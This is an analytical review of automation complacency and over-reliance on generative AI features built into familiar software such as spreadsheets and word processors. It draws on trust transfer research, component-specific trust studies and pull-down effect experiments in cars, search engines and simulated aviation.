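# Automation complacency and over-reliance on AI features in familiar software

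## The question and the terms it needs

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully because one assumes it is working. The term grew out of aviation accidents in which pilots and air-traffic controllers had stopped checking a system that seemed fine, and researchers now study the same lapse in hospitals, factories and offices. Over-reliance, a closely related problem, means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Both problems have reached everyday software because search engines, word processors, legal databases and medical record systems now include generative AI features, which compose an answer where the older product looked one up or calculated it.

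A spreadsheet shows the difference. The SUM function adds up a range of cells and returns the same correct total every time. Google Sheets also has an AI function, which sends a written request to a language model and puts the reply in the sheet. Google recommends it for jobs such as summarising customer feedback or sorting emails, and warns that its AI features may produce inaccurate information. A wrong reply can look plausible, and it appears in the same grid as the totals.

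Microsoft previewed a similar function for Excel, called COPILOT. In the help page *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft told users to use ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility, and warned that the function's results might change over time even with the same inputs. In *Excel's Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands*, Office Watch tested what happens when someone ignores that advice. The testers asked the function to "sum the numbers above" and got 15, which was wrong, then added the word "all" and got a very different answer. This was probably because the formula named no cells. The function works only from the request and the ranges in the formula, so the model may have had no numbers to add. It still returned a number, whereas Excel's older formulas usually return an error code when something essential is missing.

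The test is a single case, and Office Watch thought it a foolish way to use the function. Microsoft has since announced, in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), that it would remove COPILOT from Excel on 14 September 2026 and keep its AI assistant in a pane at the side of the sheet. Office Watch, in *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026), pointed out that users of the side pane have to read an answer, judge it and paste it in by hand, while a formula's answer simply appears.

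Here, the spreadsheet is the host product and the AI function is an embedded AI feature. The question is whether the trust people have built up over years of using SUM extends to the AI function, and whether that trust then leads them to accept its errors. Someone might trust the AI function because they trust the spreadsheet, yet still check every reply. People might also accept errors from a function they distrust because they are too busy to check its replies.

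### Trust and reliance

Much later research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output.

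Lee and See use a chain from social psychology to explain how trust influences reliance without determining it. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the decision.

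The gap between trust and reliance matters because researchers often measure trust with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, or use a system they trust little because they must. A survey showing that people trust the AI in their word processor would therefore not establish whether they rely on it appropriately.

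Records of behaviour have the opposite weakness. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user had replied. In 28.7% of them the user visibly asked for support or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin label the other 71.3% "accepting", but this means only that the user carried on without objecting. Some of those users may have checked elsewhere or not believed the answer. People who read the answer and left are missing from the data. Because the log records only what people typed, the 71.3% does not measure the share of users who trusted the chatbot or the share it misled.

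### Complacency, bias and their opposite

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting output that is right. Older research on automation calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse, and Lee and See give cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused an automated navigation system when they failed to step in after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it. Both terms describe behaviour, so accepting the code is over-reliance whatever the programmer felt about the tool. Over-reliance is usually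 unintentional.

Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, means following an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is a failure to monitor the automation adequately. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey noted that researchers had typically studied the two separately, but argued for a single explanation of both.

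Automation bias and complacency are easiest to tell apart by the kind of error that exposes them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, pair automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. For example, an AI feature in a medical record system might draft a summary of a patient's history. A doctor who copies a wrong drug dose from the summary shows automation bias, while a doctor who doesn't notice that it leaves out an allergy shows complacency. A single paragraph of generated text can contain both kinds of error, which makes it harder to supervise than a warning light.

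### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See think people's trust in automation should match what the automation can do, and they describe this match by three properties.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is called overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is called distrust and may lead to disuse. For example, a user who expects an AI feature to be right nine times in ten is well calibrated if it is right that often.

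Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a feature summarises short documents correctly 98% of the time and long ones 60% of the time. A user whose confidence falls only from 90% to 85% as the documents get longer has poor resolution, because their trust drops much less than the feature's accuracy. General warnings do little to improve resolution. According to Office Watch, every COPILOT formula in Excel carried a notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect, whether the answer was right or wrong. Such a notice might lower a user's trust in the function as a whole, but it doesn't help them tell which results are correct.

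Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust reflects the capability of each function or mode, and low when it reflects the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust rises and falls with the system's performance. This matters for AI features because their makers replace the underlying models, so a user who tested a feature in spring may be relying on a different model by autumn.

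The spreadsheet question is mostly about functional specificity. If a workbook has 990 ordinary formulas, all correct, and 10 AI cells, 2 of them wrong, then 998 of its 1,000 cells are right, or 99.8%. A user who expects any given cell to be right 99.8% of the time is perfectly calibrated to the workbook as a whole but badly overtrusts the AI cells, which are right only 80% of the time. This can happen even if everything the user has learned from long experience with spreadsheets is correct, because the error is applying the workbook's average to the AI cells.

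Lee and See's account of trust helps explain why the average is misleading here. People may trust automation for its performance (how well it has worked so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it to do). SUM has a long record, and anyone can check its method by hand. A new AI function has the same maker and appears in the same grid, but it lacks that record, and few of its users could say how it arrives at an answer.

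### Counting the errors

Trust is hard to observe, but anyone who knows which outputs were right can measure reliance directly. Suppose an embedded AI feature makes 200 suggestions, 180 right and 20 wrong, and the user accepts 171 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | All suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 171 | 15 | 186 |
| Rejected | 9 | 5 | 14 |
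| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The acceptance rate is 186 out of 200, or 93%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions that the user accepted, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is the share of right suggestions that the user rejected, 9 out of 180, or 5%.

The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the feature was doing well or the user wasn't paying attention. The same 186 acceptances could have included all 180 right suggestions and only 6 wrong ones, which would make over-reliance 30% and under-reliance zero. They could also have included all 20 wrong suggestions and 166 right ones, which would make over-reliance 100%. Anything in between is possible too. The meaning of the rate also depends on how often the feature is right. If all 200 suggestions had been right, a user who accepted 93% of them would have made no mistakes except rejecting 14 good ones.

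The user in the table checks the suggestions, but not very effectively. They accept 95% of right suggestions and 75% of wrong ones, so they can tell the two apart to some extent. This lowers the error rate from 10% of what the feature proposed (20 out of 200) to about 8% of what they accepted (15 out of 186), but they reject 9 good suggestions to catch 5 bad ones. They might still be perfectly calibrated, in the sense of knowing that the feature is right 90% of the time, because knowing the overall error rate does not tell them which suggestions are wrong.

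*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with an explanation. The group with the extra verdicts accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but it also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). Its overall accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%, because it agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, but accepting all the advice would have given 75%.

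The evidence on wrong advice is weaker than the evidence on right advice. The differences between the experiment's four groups in how often people accepted wrong advice could have been due to chance, although a pooled comparison did find that showing the separate verdicts made people less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because accuracy and acceptance can both improve while people get no better at spotting errors.

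Figures from different studies are hard to compare because researchers do not all count in the same way. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Most of the 22 asked people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, which allows a stricter measure that counts people as misled only if they started with the right answer and gave it up. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, used this kind of measure and found that the AI misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help. The 1.7% is not comparable with the 75% in the table, because the 75% includes suggestions on which the user would have been wrong without help.

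For embedded features, usually only the simpler count is available, because few people write their own summary of a document before reading the one their word processor offers. Even the simpler count assumes that each output is either right or wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A study's over-reliance rate will depend on how the researchers classify a summary with nine accurate sentences and one false one.

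### Three views of what happens inside a familiar product

Three views could explain why people accept an embedded feature's errors. The first, which draws on trust transfer theory, is that people extend their trust in the host product to the AI feature because they see the two as connected. The second is that people form a separate level of trust for each part of a system, called component-specific trust, so they can rely on a spreadsheet's SUM function while doubting the AI function beside it. The third, which has its roots in experiments on people monitoring machines while busy with other work, is that effort and attention matter more than trust, and errors get through when checking takes more time and effort than people can spare.

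## The view that trust in a product carries over to its AI feature

Someone who finds a new AI function in their spreadsheet has no experience of it. According to trust transfer theory, they base their trust in it on what they know about the spreadsheet and the company that makes it. Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, developed the theory for the early years of online shopping, when customers often came across shops they had never heard of. Other researchers have since applied it to products with built-in AI, including self-driving cars.

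### From a trusted source to an unknown target

The theory starts with a source that a person trusts and a target that they do not know, such as a well-known website and an obscure one that it links to. The link makes the two seem related. Stewart splits this perceived tie into perceived interaction, meaning that the two organisations appear to do business together, and perceived similarity. The stronger the tie, the more readily people put the source and the target in one category. Entitativity is the psychological term for how much separate things look like a single group.

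Trust spreads within the category because people quickly form an impression of a close-knit group and then interpret new information to fit it, as Stewart and Zhang (2002) explain in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links*. Once people decide that one member is trustworthy, they tend to assume the others are too. They come to see the unknown shop as competent, honest and predictable, and so become more willing to buy from it.

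Under this theory, trust should carry over only when people perceive a connection between the product and the feature, though a good deal may carry over even if that connection isn't real. The theory concerns the trust people have before they try something themselves, so it should apply best to their first weeks with a new AI feature. It doesn't cover how long that trust would last after the feature makes a few visible mistakes.

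Stewart tested the theory in an experiment. A link from one website to another made participants more likely to think the two organisations had a business relationship and were similar, and both perceptions raised their trust in the linked site. Participants who saw a picture of a building on a shop's website, which suggested the shop had physical premises, reported a stronger intention to buy from it.

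Stewart and Zhang used much the same method to find out which kinds of link transfer trust. Their participants shopped for a laptop and visited the site of a computing magazine, which people tended to trust, and the site of a vendor they did not know. Some saw no link between the two, while others saw the vendor's logo labelled as an advertiser or as a partner. In a small pretest with 114 usable responses, participants who saw any link perceived much more business interaction between the magazine and the vendor than those who saw none, but not reliably more similarity. Perceived interaction predicted trust in the vendor (a coefficient of 0.21), but perceived similarity did not (−0.05).

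Stewart and Zhang expected the partner label to work better than the advertiser label, since anyone with money can buy an advertisement, while a partnership is harder to enter and lasts longer. The pretest supported this, but the difference was small and later work has not reproduced it. Proximity alone may be enough for trust to carry over. *Contrast and Assimilation Effects on Consumers' Trust in Internet Companies* describes an experiment in which unfamiliar companies benefited when the links around theirs led to more familiar organisations.

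### Why a feature inside the window is a strong case

An embedded AI feature is more closely tied to its host product than the laptop vendor was to the magazine. The vendor was a different company, one click away. An AI button in a word processor usually carries the same company name as the word processor, opens in the same window and works on the document the user is writing. It also sits in a toolbar among functions that have worked for years, and this kind of association seems to have helped the unfamiliar firms.

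*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about generative AI in general. People reach a language model through applications, devices and internet infrastructure, so their trust in it should depend on the reliability of those layers as well as on the model's performance. The claim is theoretical but plausible, since a reply that comes quickly, in a program that never crashes, may seem more dependable than it is.

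This view is weakest in assuming that users see the AI feature as similar to the rest of the product. A user who knows that SUM calculates while the AI function composes a reply has good reason to see them as different, and the theory would then predict less transfer of trust.

Stewart's theory is about a person who sees two things and a connection between them, so it doesn't fit a user who doesn't know that a feature uses AI. A nurse who takes an AI summary for one more page of the medical record system sees only one thing, and so has never made a judgement about the AI that trust in the system could influence. A colleague might know that the summary comes from AI and trust it because of the company behind it. In both cases, the user trusts the feature because of the host product's reputation, but a label saying that the summary comes from AI could help the nurse and might do little for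 the colleague.

### A survey about self-driving cars

*Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Renner, Lins and colleagues, 2021) used the self-driving car, which combines a familiar product with AI, to test whether people transfer trust from both to the car. The researchers recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 379 after dropping 31 who failed attention checks and 22 who rushed.

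Each participant thought of an AI company that they knew, liked and considered trustworthy, or chose one from a list that included Microsoft, Apple and Google. They rated their trust in the company and its technology, then did the same for a car maker. After reading an unrelated text, they imagined their employer was offering them a company car, either a conventional one or one that could drive itself on the highway. The description said the AI company and the car maker had partnered to provide the self-driving car. Participants then rated how likely they were to choose the self-driving car and how much they trusted it and its provider.

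Renner and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once and expresses the strength of each as a path coefficient. A coefficient of .270 from trust in vehicles to trust in the self-driving car means people whose trust in vehicles was one standard deviation higher tended to trust the self-driving car 0.27 standard deviations more, with the other variables in the model held constant.

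The researchers ran four versions of the model. One combined trust in the provider with trust in the technology. Two included only one kind of trust each, because participants' answers about the two overlapped too much to include both in one model. The last replaced the usual questions about trust in AI technology, about things like reliability, with questions about whether AI is fair and explainable.

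| Path | Combined trust | Provider only | Technology only | Technology, with AI rated on fairness and explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in vehicles to trust in self-driving car | .270 | .270 | .292 | .377 |
| Trust in AI to trust in self-driving car | .288 | .345 | .264 | .160 |
| General propensity to trust to trust in self-driving car | .302 | .186 | .346 | .354 |
| Trust in self-driving car to intention to choose it | .775 | .674 | .712 | .712 |

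All these coefficients are statistically significant, though the .160 only narrowly. Renner and colleagues conclude that people transfer trust from both sources and that neither dominates, and they describe both effects as small. The fourth version originally included questions about transparency and accountability, but the answers were not consistent enough with one another to keep the questions. Renner and colleagues suspect that people found these qualities hard to judge in technology whose workings they could not see.

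The provider model is the most relevant to software because a host product and its AI feature often share a provider. People who trusted the car maker more also trusted the provider of the self-driving car more, with a coefficient of .270. The coefficient for trust in the AI company was higher, at .345, but the margins of error overlap too much to rank the two.

If participants' trust in the cars they knew carried over to the self-driving car, it did so only partly. On a 100-point scale, their average agreement that the technology was very reliable was about 83 for the cars they knew, 79 for the AI they knew and 74 for the self-driving car.

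General propensity to trust, the tendency to give new technology and other people the benefit of the doubt, directly predicted trust in the self-driving car about as well as trust in vehicles or trust in AI did. It also predicted trust in vehicles (.303) and trust in AI (.421). Multiplying the coefficients along each indirect path and adding the products to the direct coefficient gives a total of about .50. So in this survey, people's general propensity to trust predicted their trust in the new car better than their trust in cars did.

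### What the survey can and cannot support

The survey did not vary the strength of the tie between the car maker and the AI company, the step that distinguishes trust transfer from other explanations. All participants read that the two were partners, so there was no group with a weak tie for comparison. Renner and colleagues also did not measure how strong the tie seemed to participants, which they list as a limitation. Stewart's experiment did vary the tie, but it used websites.

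Without that comparison, the coefficients could partly reflect general enthusiasm for technology. A person who loves gadgets might rate cars, AI and self-driving cars highly without trust in one affecting trust in another. Participants also answered everything in one sitting, so the survey can't establish that trust in the source came first. Renner and colleagues adjusted for general propensity to trust. They also asked about irrelevant things, such as whether bears are amazing animals, to detect people who give high ratings to everything, and found that this tendency made little difference. But they adjusted for participants' general attitude towards AI only when estimating intention to choose the self-driving car, not trust in it, so enthusiasm for AI could account for some of the link between trust in AI and trust in the car.

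Participants also had to think of companies they already trusted, so the survey provides little evidence about people who are lukewarm about the host product or use it only because their employer does. This could have distorted the result in either direction, though leaving out distrustful people narrows the range of answers, which tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is.

Even if trust carries over equally to the AI features of cars, search engines and spreadsheets, it would be more justified in the car than in the spreadsheet. A self-driving car depends on the brakes and steering of an ordinary car, so someone who trusts a maker's brakes has a good reason to trust its self-driving model a bit more. The arithmetic in a spreadsheet does nothing to make an AI function's replies correct. A search engine is in between, because an AI summary of search results can only be as good as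 the pages the engine finds, though it can still misreport them.

The model's outcome, the intention to choose the car, is another problem. The path from trust to intention is strong, at .775 in the combined version, but participants answered both sets of questions so similarly that a standard check could barely distinguish trust from intention. Part of that .775 may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. More importantly, nobody rode in the car or saw it make a mistake, so the survey can't show whether trust led anyone to accept errors.

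### Can one trusted source make up for another?

*Understanding the Necessary Conditions of Multi-Source Trust Transfer in Artificial Intelligence*, by Renner, Lins and colleagues, uses the same survey to test whether a minimum of trust in both cars and AI is necessary for high trust in a self-driving car. An ordinary model estimates average effects and allows high trust in cars to make up for low trust in AI. The paper's method instead looks for combinations that are missing from the data. If nobody with low trust in cars has high trust in the self-driving car, then some trust in cars may be a precondition.

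To trust the self-driving technology at 60% of the scale, participants needed to trust vehicle technology at about 31% and AI technology at only about 11%. To trust the provider of the self-driving car, they needed to trust the car maker but not the AI company.

This result is the closest to the worry about embedded features, because it suggests that a person who would hesitate to use a chatbot from an AI company they distrust might accept the same model's output from a word processor they have used for twenty years. The evidence is thin, however, because the analysis reuses the same answers about an imaginary car and so isn't an independent test. Renner and colleagues had predicted that trust in both providers would be necessary, and they suggest the result differed because people did not yet associate AI companies with building cars. That explanation may not hold for office software, since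 participants could pick Microsoft or Google, which both make office software, as their AI provider.

### What may strengthen or weaken the transfer

In a later study, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer*, Renner, Lins and colleagues interviewed 25 drivers in Germany for about 15 minutes each. Most had already used driving aids such as lane-keeping. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and proposed three factors that may change how much trust passes from each source.

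The first is control. When AI only helps with the driving, the driver and the vehicle are in charge, and people mainly ask whether the vehicle will work. Once the AI drives, people feel they have lost control and start to ask whether they can rely on it. Trust in vehicles should then matter less and trust in AI more. Accessibility, meaning how far people can notice a source while using the product, should have the same effect. One driver said they would probably not perceive the AI behind a self-driving car.

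The pattern reversed for share of value created, which concerns companies. When a car had only a few AI functions, drivers credited the AI company with most of what was new, so their trust in that company mattered more. For a fully self-driving car, they tended to see the car maker as the real provider, perhaps because it had learned to build AI or had bought a company that could.

Applied to software, control and accessibility suggest that people transfer the most trust from a product to its least conspicuous AI features. An AI function that fills in a few cells leaves the user in charge and looks like the rest of the spreadsheet, so people would judge it largely by their trust in the spreadsheet. An assistant that builds the whole workbook on request is plainly AI, so people would draw more on their opinion of AI. If that is right, companies could increase the transfer of trust just by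 making the AI less conspicuous. But the drivers, whose average age was 29, were talking about cars, and Renner and colleagues did not test any of their proposals statistically. The pattern for companies also complicates this prediction, since it implies that a small AI function would lead people to think more about the AI company.

### Changing the name and keeping the performance

A randomised experiment can avoid many of the survey's problems. If researchers show people the same system under different names, a difference in trust between the groups must come from the name. In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) used a similar design in an online study of cars. They introduced 519 people to a system that drives the car under certain conditions, and separately varied what they said about the brand's reputation (below average, average or above average)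 and the system's reliability (low or high). Another online study, *Calibration of Trust Expectancies in Conditionally Automated Driving by Brand, Reliability Information and Introductionary Videos* (Forster, Kraus and colleagues, 2018), combined brand and reliability information with introductory videos. These designs can separate the effects of brand and stated performance on trust. However, they measure expectations, because participants judged a car from information about it and had no wrong outputs to catch.

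An older test used real search engine output. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz (2009), in *Brand and its Effect on User Perception of Search Engine Performance*, took Google's results for four searches, such as "camping Mexico" and "techno music", and removed everything that identified Google. They then put the same results under the logos and search boxes of Google, Yahoo!, Microsoft's MSN Live Search and an unknown in-house engine. The 32 participants, aged 18 to 25 and recruited at an American university, used each engine once, with a different search each time.

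Because the results were the same, any difference between the engines had to come from the branding or from chance. *Brand awareness and the evaluation of search results*, an earlier report of the experiment, reported a 25% gap in average relevance ratings between the highest-rated and lowest-rated engines. Jansen and colleagues also found that participants examined 123 links under the Yahoo! name, 100 under Google's, 88 under the unknown engine's and 84 under MSN's. Participants ended four of the 32 searches on the unknown engine by leaving for another search engine, compared with one or two on each of the others.

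This is good evidence that a name can change how people judge identical output. The ranking of the search engines fits trust transfer less well. Of the 32 participants, 31 said they used Google and only 10 Yahoo!, yet Yahoo! ranked first for links examined. The unknown engine did slightly better than MSN, a major brand that only one participant used. So familiarity alone doesn't explain the pattern, and with so few participants some of it may be noise. The participants were also choosing among links to pages they could open and read, while a generated answer gives the user one text to accept or doubt.

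Jansen and colleagues nonetheless concluded that people placed a high degree of trust in the major brands and were more engaged in the search when they used lesser-known ones. If the same held for AI features, a familiar name would make people less careful as well as raise their ratings. The counts only modestly support the claim about engagement. On the unknown engine, people looked at fewer links than on Google or Yahoo!, though they were quicker to rewrite the search or go elsewhere. That is a kind of engagement, but not quite the same as checking the results.

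### Search engines and chatbots

*Consumer Responses to Generative AI Chatbots Versus Search Engines for Product Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment comparing a familiar tool with an AI one. Two researchers at Pace University in New York asked students to imagine typing "buy a laptop" and showed them three laptops with prices and pictures. Half the students saw them as search engine results and half as a chatbot's reply. The researchers recruited 260 students and analysed the answers of 211, excluding those who said they had paid little or no attention.

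The students were more familiar with the search engine version and preferred it. Their average preference was 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the chatbot version. They were also somewhat more willing to give the company behind it personal and financial information (3.01 compared with 2.71). A further analysis suggested that familiarity explained part of both differences, and that it mattered more among students who felt a stronger relationship with the company.

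The paper reports average familiarity scores of 5.58 and 5.13 on a 5-point scale, so either the scale or the scores must be wrong. It gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference in willingness to share information, but the F statistic beside it (3.78) corresponds to about 0.05, which makes the result borderline. Only the chatbot version opened with a chatty introduction offering to help narrow down the options, so some students may have disliked the introduction rather than the unfamiliar tool.

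In one result that points the other way, the students rated the chatbot's results as less biased than the search engine's, with average bias scores of 2.28 and 2.54. This score combined questions about whether the results were impartial, unbiased, objective and based on facts, so it comes closer than the other measures to capturing whether students believed what they read. The researchers' explanation is that people who know search engines well also know that companies pay to appear in them. Long use of a product can teach people its faults, so they might carry suspicion as well as trust over to a new AI feature.

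People's stated preferences among AI tools don't depend only on the host product. According to YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), 33.7% of American adults who had recently used generative AI said they most preferred ChatGPT, which became known as a separate application. Microsoft Copilot, which is built into Microsoft's office programs, had 8.2%, and Apple's Siri had 7.7%. However, Gemini, which Google puts into products that people already use, came second with 18.2% and had gained the most. These figures don't measure trust, and someone who prefers ChatGPT may still accept whatever Copilot writes in a document because it is already there.

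The Pace experiment has the same gap, because it compared a search engine with a separate chatbot and neither group saw an AI answer inside the search engine. A more direct test would show people the same AI answers, some of them wrong, in a familiar product and in an unfamiliar one, and count how many of the wrong answers they accept in each.

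## The view that users judge the AI feature separately

People who use a product every day get many chances to learn which of its parts work. People with component-specific trust change their trust in a part only when that part does better or worse than they expected. The opposite is system-wide trust, in which a person treats all parts as equally reliable, so one part's failure lowers their trust in the rest.

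Most researchers think component-specific trust is the better habit. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, call it ideal because a fault in one part doesn't bias the operator's view of unrelated parts. But in some systems, such as a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, an operator is right to stop using all the subsystems after one fails.

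Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) give that example in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, and trace the idea to two experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, and could control each one by hand or leave it to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. People's trust in one subsystem could change while their trust in the others stayed the same. The experiments ran over several days, so participants had time to get to know each subsystem.

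### Cruise control and lane keeping

Modern cars, like software with AI features, combine several automated functions of differing quality in one product. In *Feature-Specific Trust Calibration in Physical AI Systems*, Stocker, Richter and Ebinger (2025) repeatedly measured drivers' trust in the separate features of partly automated cars, recorded the drivers thinking aloud, and interviewed them. Trust differed significantly between features and changed as drivers gained experience.

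Two of those researchers also worked on an earlier paper, *Which partially automated driving function do drivers prefer?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and colleagues, 2024), which reports two studies on public highways with 132 drivers in total. The cars in both studies had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and lane-keeping assistance, which helps with steering. The cars in the second study also had a function that helped with changing lanes. Drivers' trust generally rose over time, and in the first study it was reflected in how much they used the automation. They trusted cruise control more than lane keeping, and in the second study they trusted the lane-change function least.

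In the first study, drivers reported more trouble operating cruise control than lane keeping, yet commented more positively on cruise control, which suggests they weren't judging the functions only on ease of use. Interviews in the second study suggested that drivers liked lane keeping less because it seemed unreliable, and the lane-change function less because it didn't seem very useful, a reason that has little to do with whether it works.

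These studies are good evidence that people tell the parts of a product apart, but weaker evidence that they judge each part independently. A driver could trust cruise control more than lane keeping and still trust both more than they otherwise would because they like the car's maker. The different ratings also don't show that drivers trusted each function the right amount, since trust could rise with use simply because nothing had gone wrong yet.

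Drivers also get an unusually clear signal when a feature fails. If lane keeping lets the car drift towards the next lane, the driver sees and feels it at once and knows which function is responsible. A wrong sentence in a document summary gives the user no such signal.

### One bad gauge among good ones

The main evidence against component-specific trust comes from simulated flying. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while monitoring two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid that helped spot faults, and the two aids were not equally reliable. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system instead of evaluating each aid separately.

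Suppose one aid is always right, another is right 75% of the time, and a person sees each equally often. If they judge both aids by a single combined record, they will expect either one to be right 87.5% of the time. They will trust the perfect aid too little and the weaker aid too much. Researchers have mostly written about the first error, which they call the pull-down effect, but the second is the bigger worry for an unreliable AI feature in a reliable product.

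With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half of the system, so it was fairly reasonable to lose confidence in all of it. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), Rice and Geels also removed the flying task and made the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. Participants still treated the reliable aids like the unreliable one. A later experiment used eight gauges, one of which could have an aid that was right only 70% of the time. It had the same result, and false alarms spread more distrust than misses did.

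In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid showed that they still largely treated the aids as one system. These rates matter more than trust ratings would, because agreeing with an aid is a form of reliance.

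Stephen Rice took part in all of these gauge experiments, but other groups have found the pull-down effect in tasks where people identify targets with the help of several drones. Lopez and colleagues describe one such study, by Walliser and colleagues, in which participants were told how well each component performed. They no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. So people can rank the parts of a system correctly and still trust the good parts less because of the worst one.

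The difference between false alarms and misses may matter for generative AI. An invented quotation in a summary is like a false alarm, because a reader can find it on the page. A missing fact is harder to discover, so it is less likely to lower users' trust.

### Imaginary flights and rental cars

Distrust also spreads between devices that do quite different jobs, at least when people imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to picture a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot announced that the automation had failed and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, wing flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. Those who read about the failure trusted the other devices less too, though they had read nothing about how reliable the others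 were.

In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Their distrust of the light also spread to devices such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes.

Rice and colleagues also looked at who was most likely to lose trust in the working devices. Age, income, gender and knowledge of automation didn't predict it. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the first study and 18% in the second. The finding is modest because people who say they react badly to failures could be expected to react badly to a described failure.

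Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, used the oxygen mask story with 392 people in the United States and India, and extended the questions from machines to staff. Participants rated their trust in the failed system, four other devices, the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. In both countries, the failure lowered trust in the other devices and in the people. Americans gave more extreme ratings than Indians, and an analysis suggested that emotion explained part of the effect. Winter, Rice and colleagues (2015), in *Consumer Trust Ratings After an Airline Accident*, found that an accident at one airline reduced trust in all airlines.

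These participants were answering a questionnaire, not flying on a plane, so their ratings had no consequences for them. It is also unclear whether they made a mistake. A passenger who knows only that the same airline maintains the landing gear has some reason to worry about it when the oxygen masks drop unprompted, because poor maintenance could affect both. The gauge experiments are better evidence of an error in judgement, since their participants could watch each aid perform.

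The passenger's reasoning applies to some software faults more than others. A wrong answer from a spreadsheet's AI function is almost no reason to doubt SUM, which works in a completely different way. But a wrong AI summary in a word processor is a fair reason to doubt the program's AI rewriting tool, which may use the same model.

### People who blame only the part that failed

Many of the gauge and drone experiments used students with little experience of the system, so researchers tested professionals. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues, called *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, supervised four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the six scenarios, one drone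 made an error. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target.

The faulty drone didn't significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three. It did take more mental effort to manage, which fits the idea that pilots were giving it special attention. The researchers had also given some of the drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this didn't affect the pilots' judgements.

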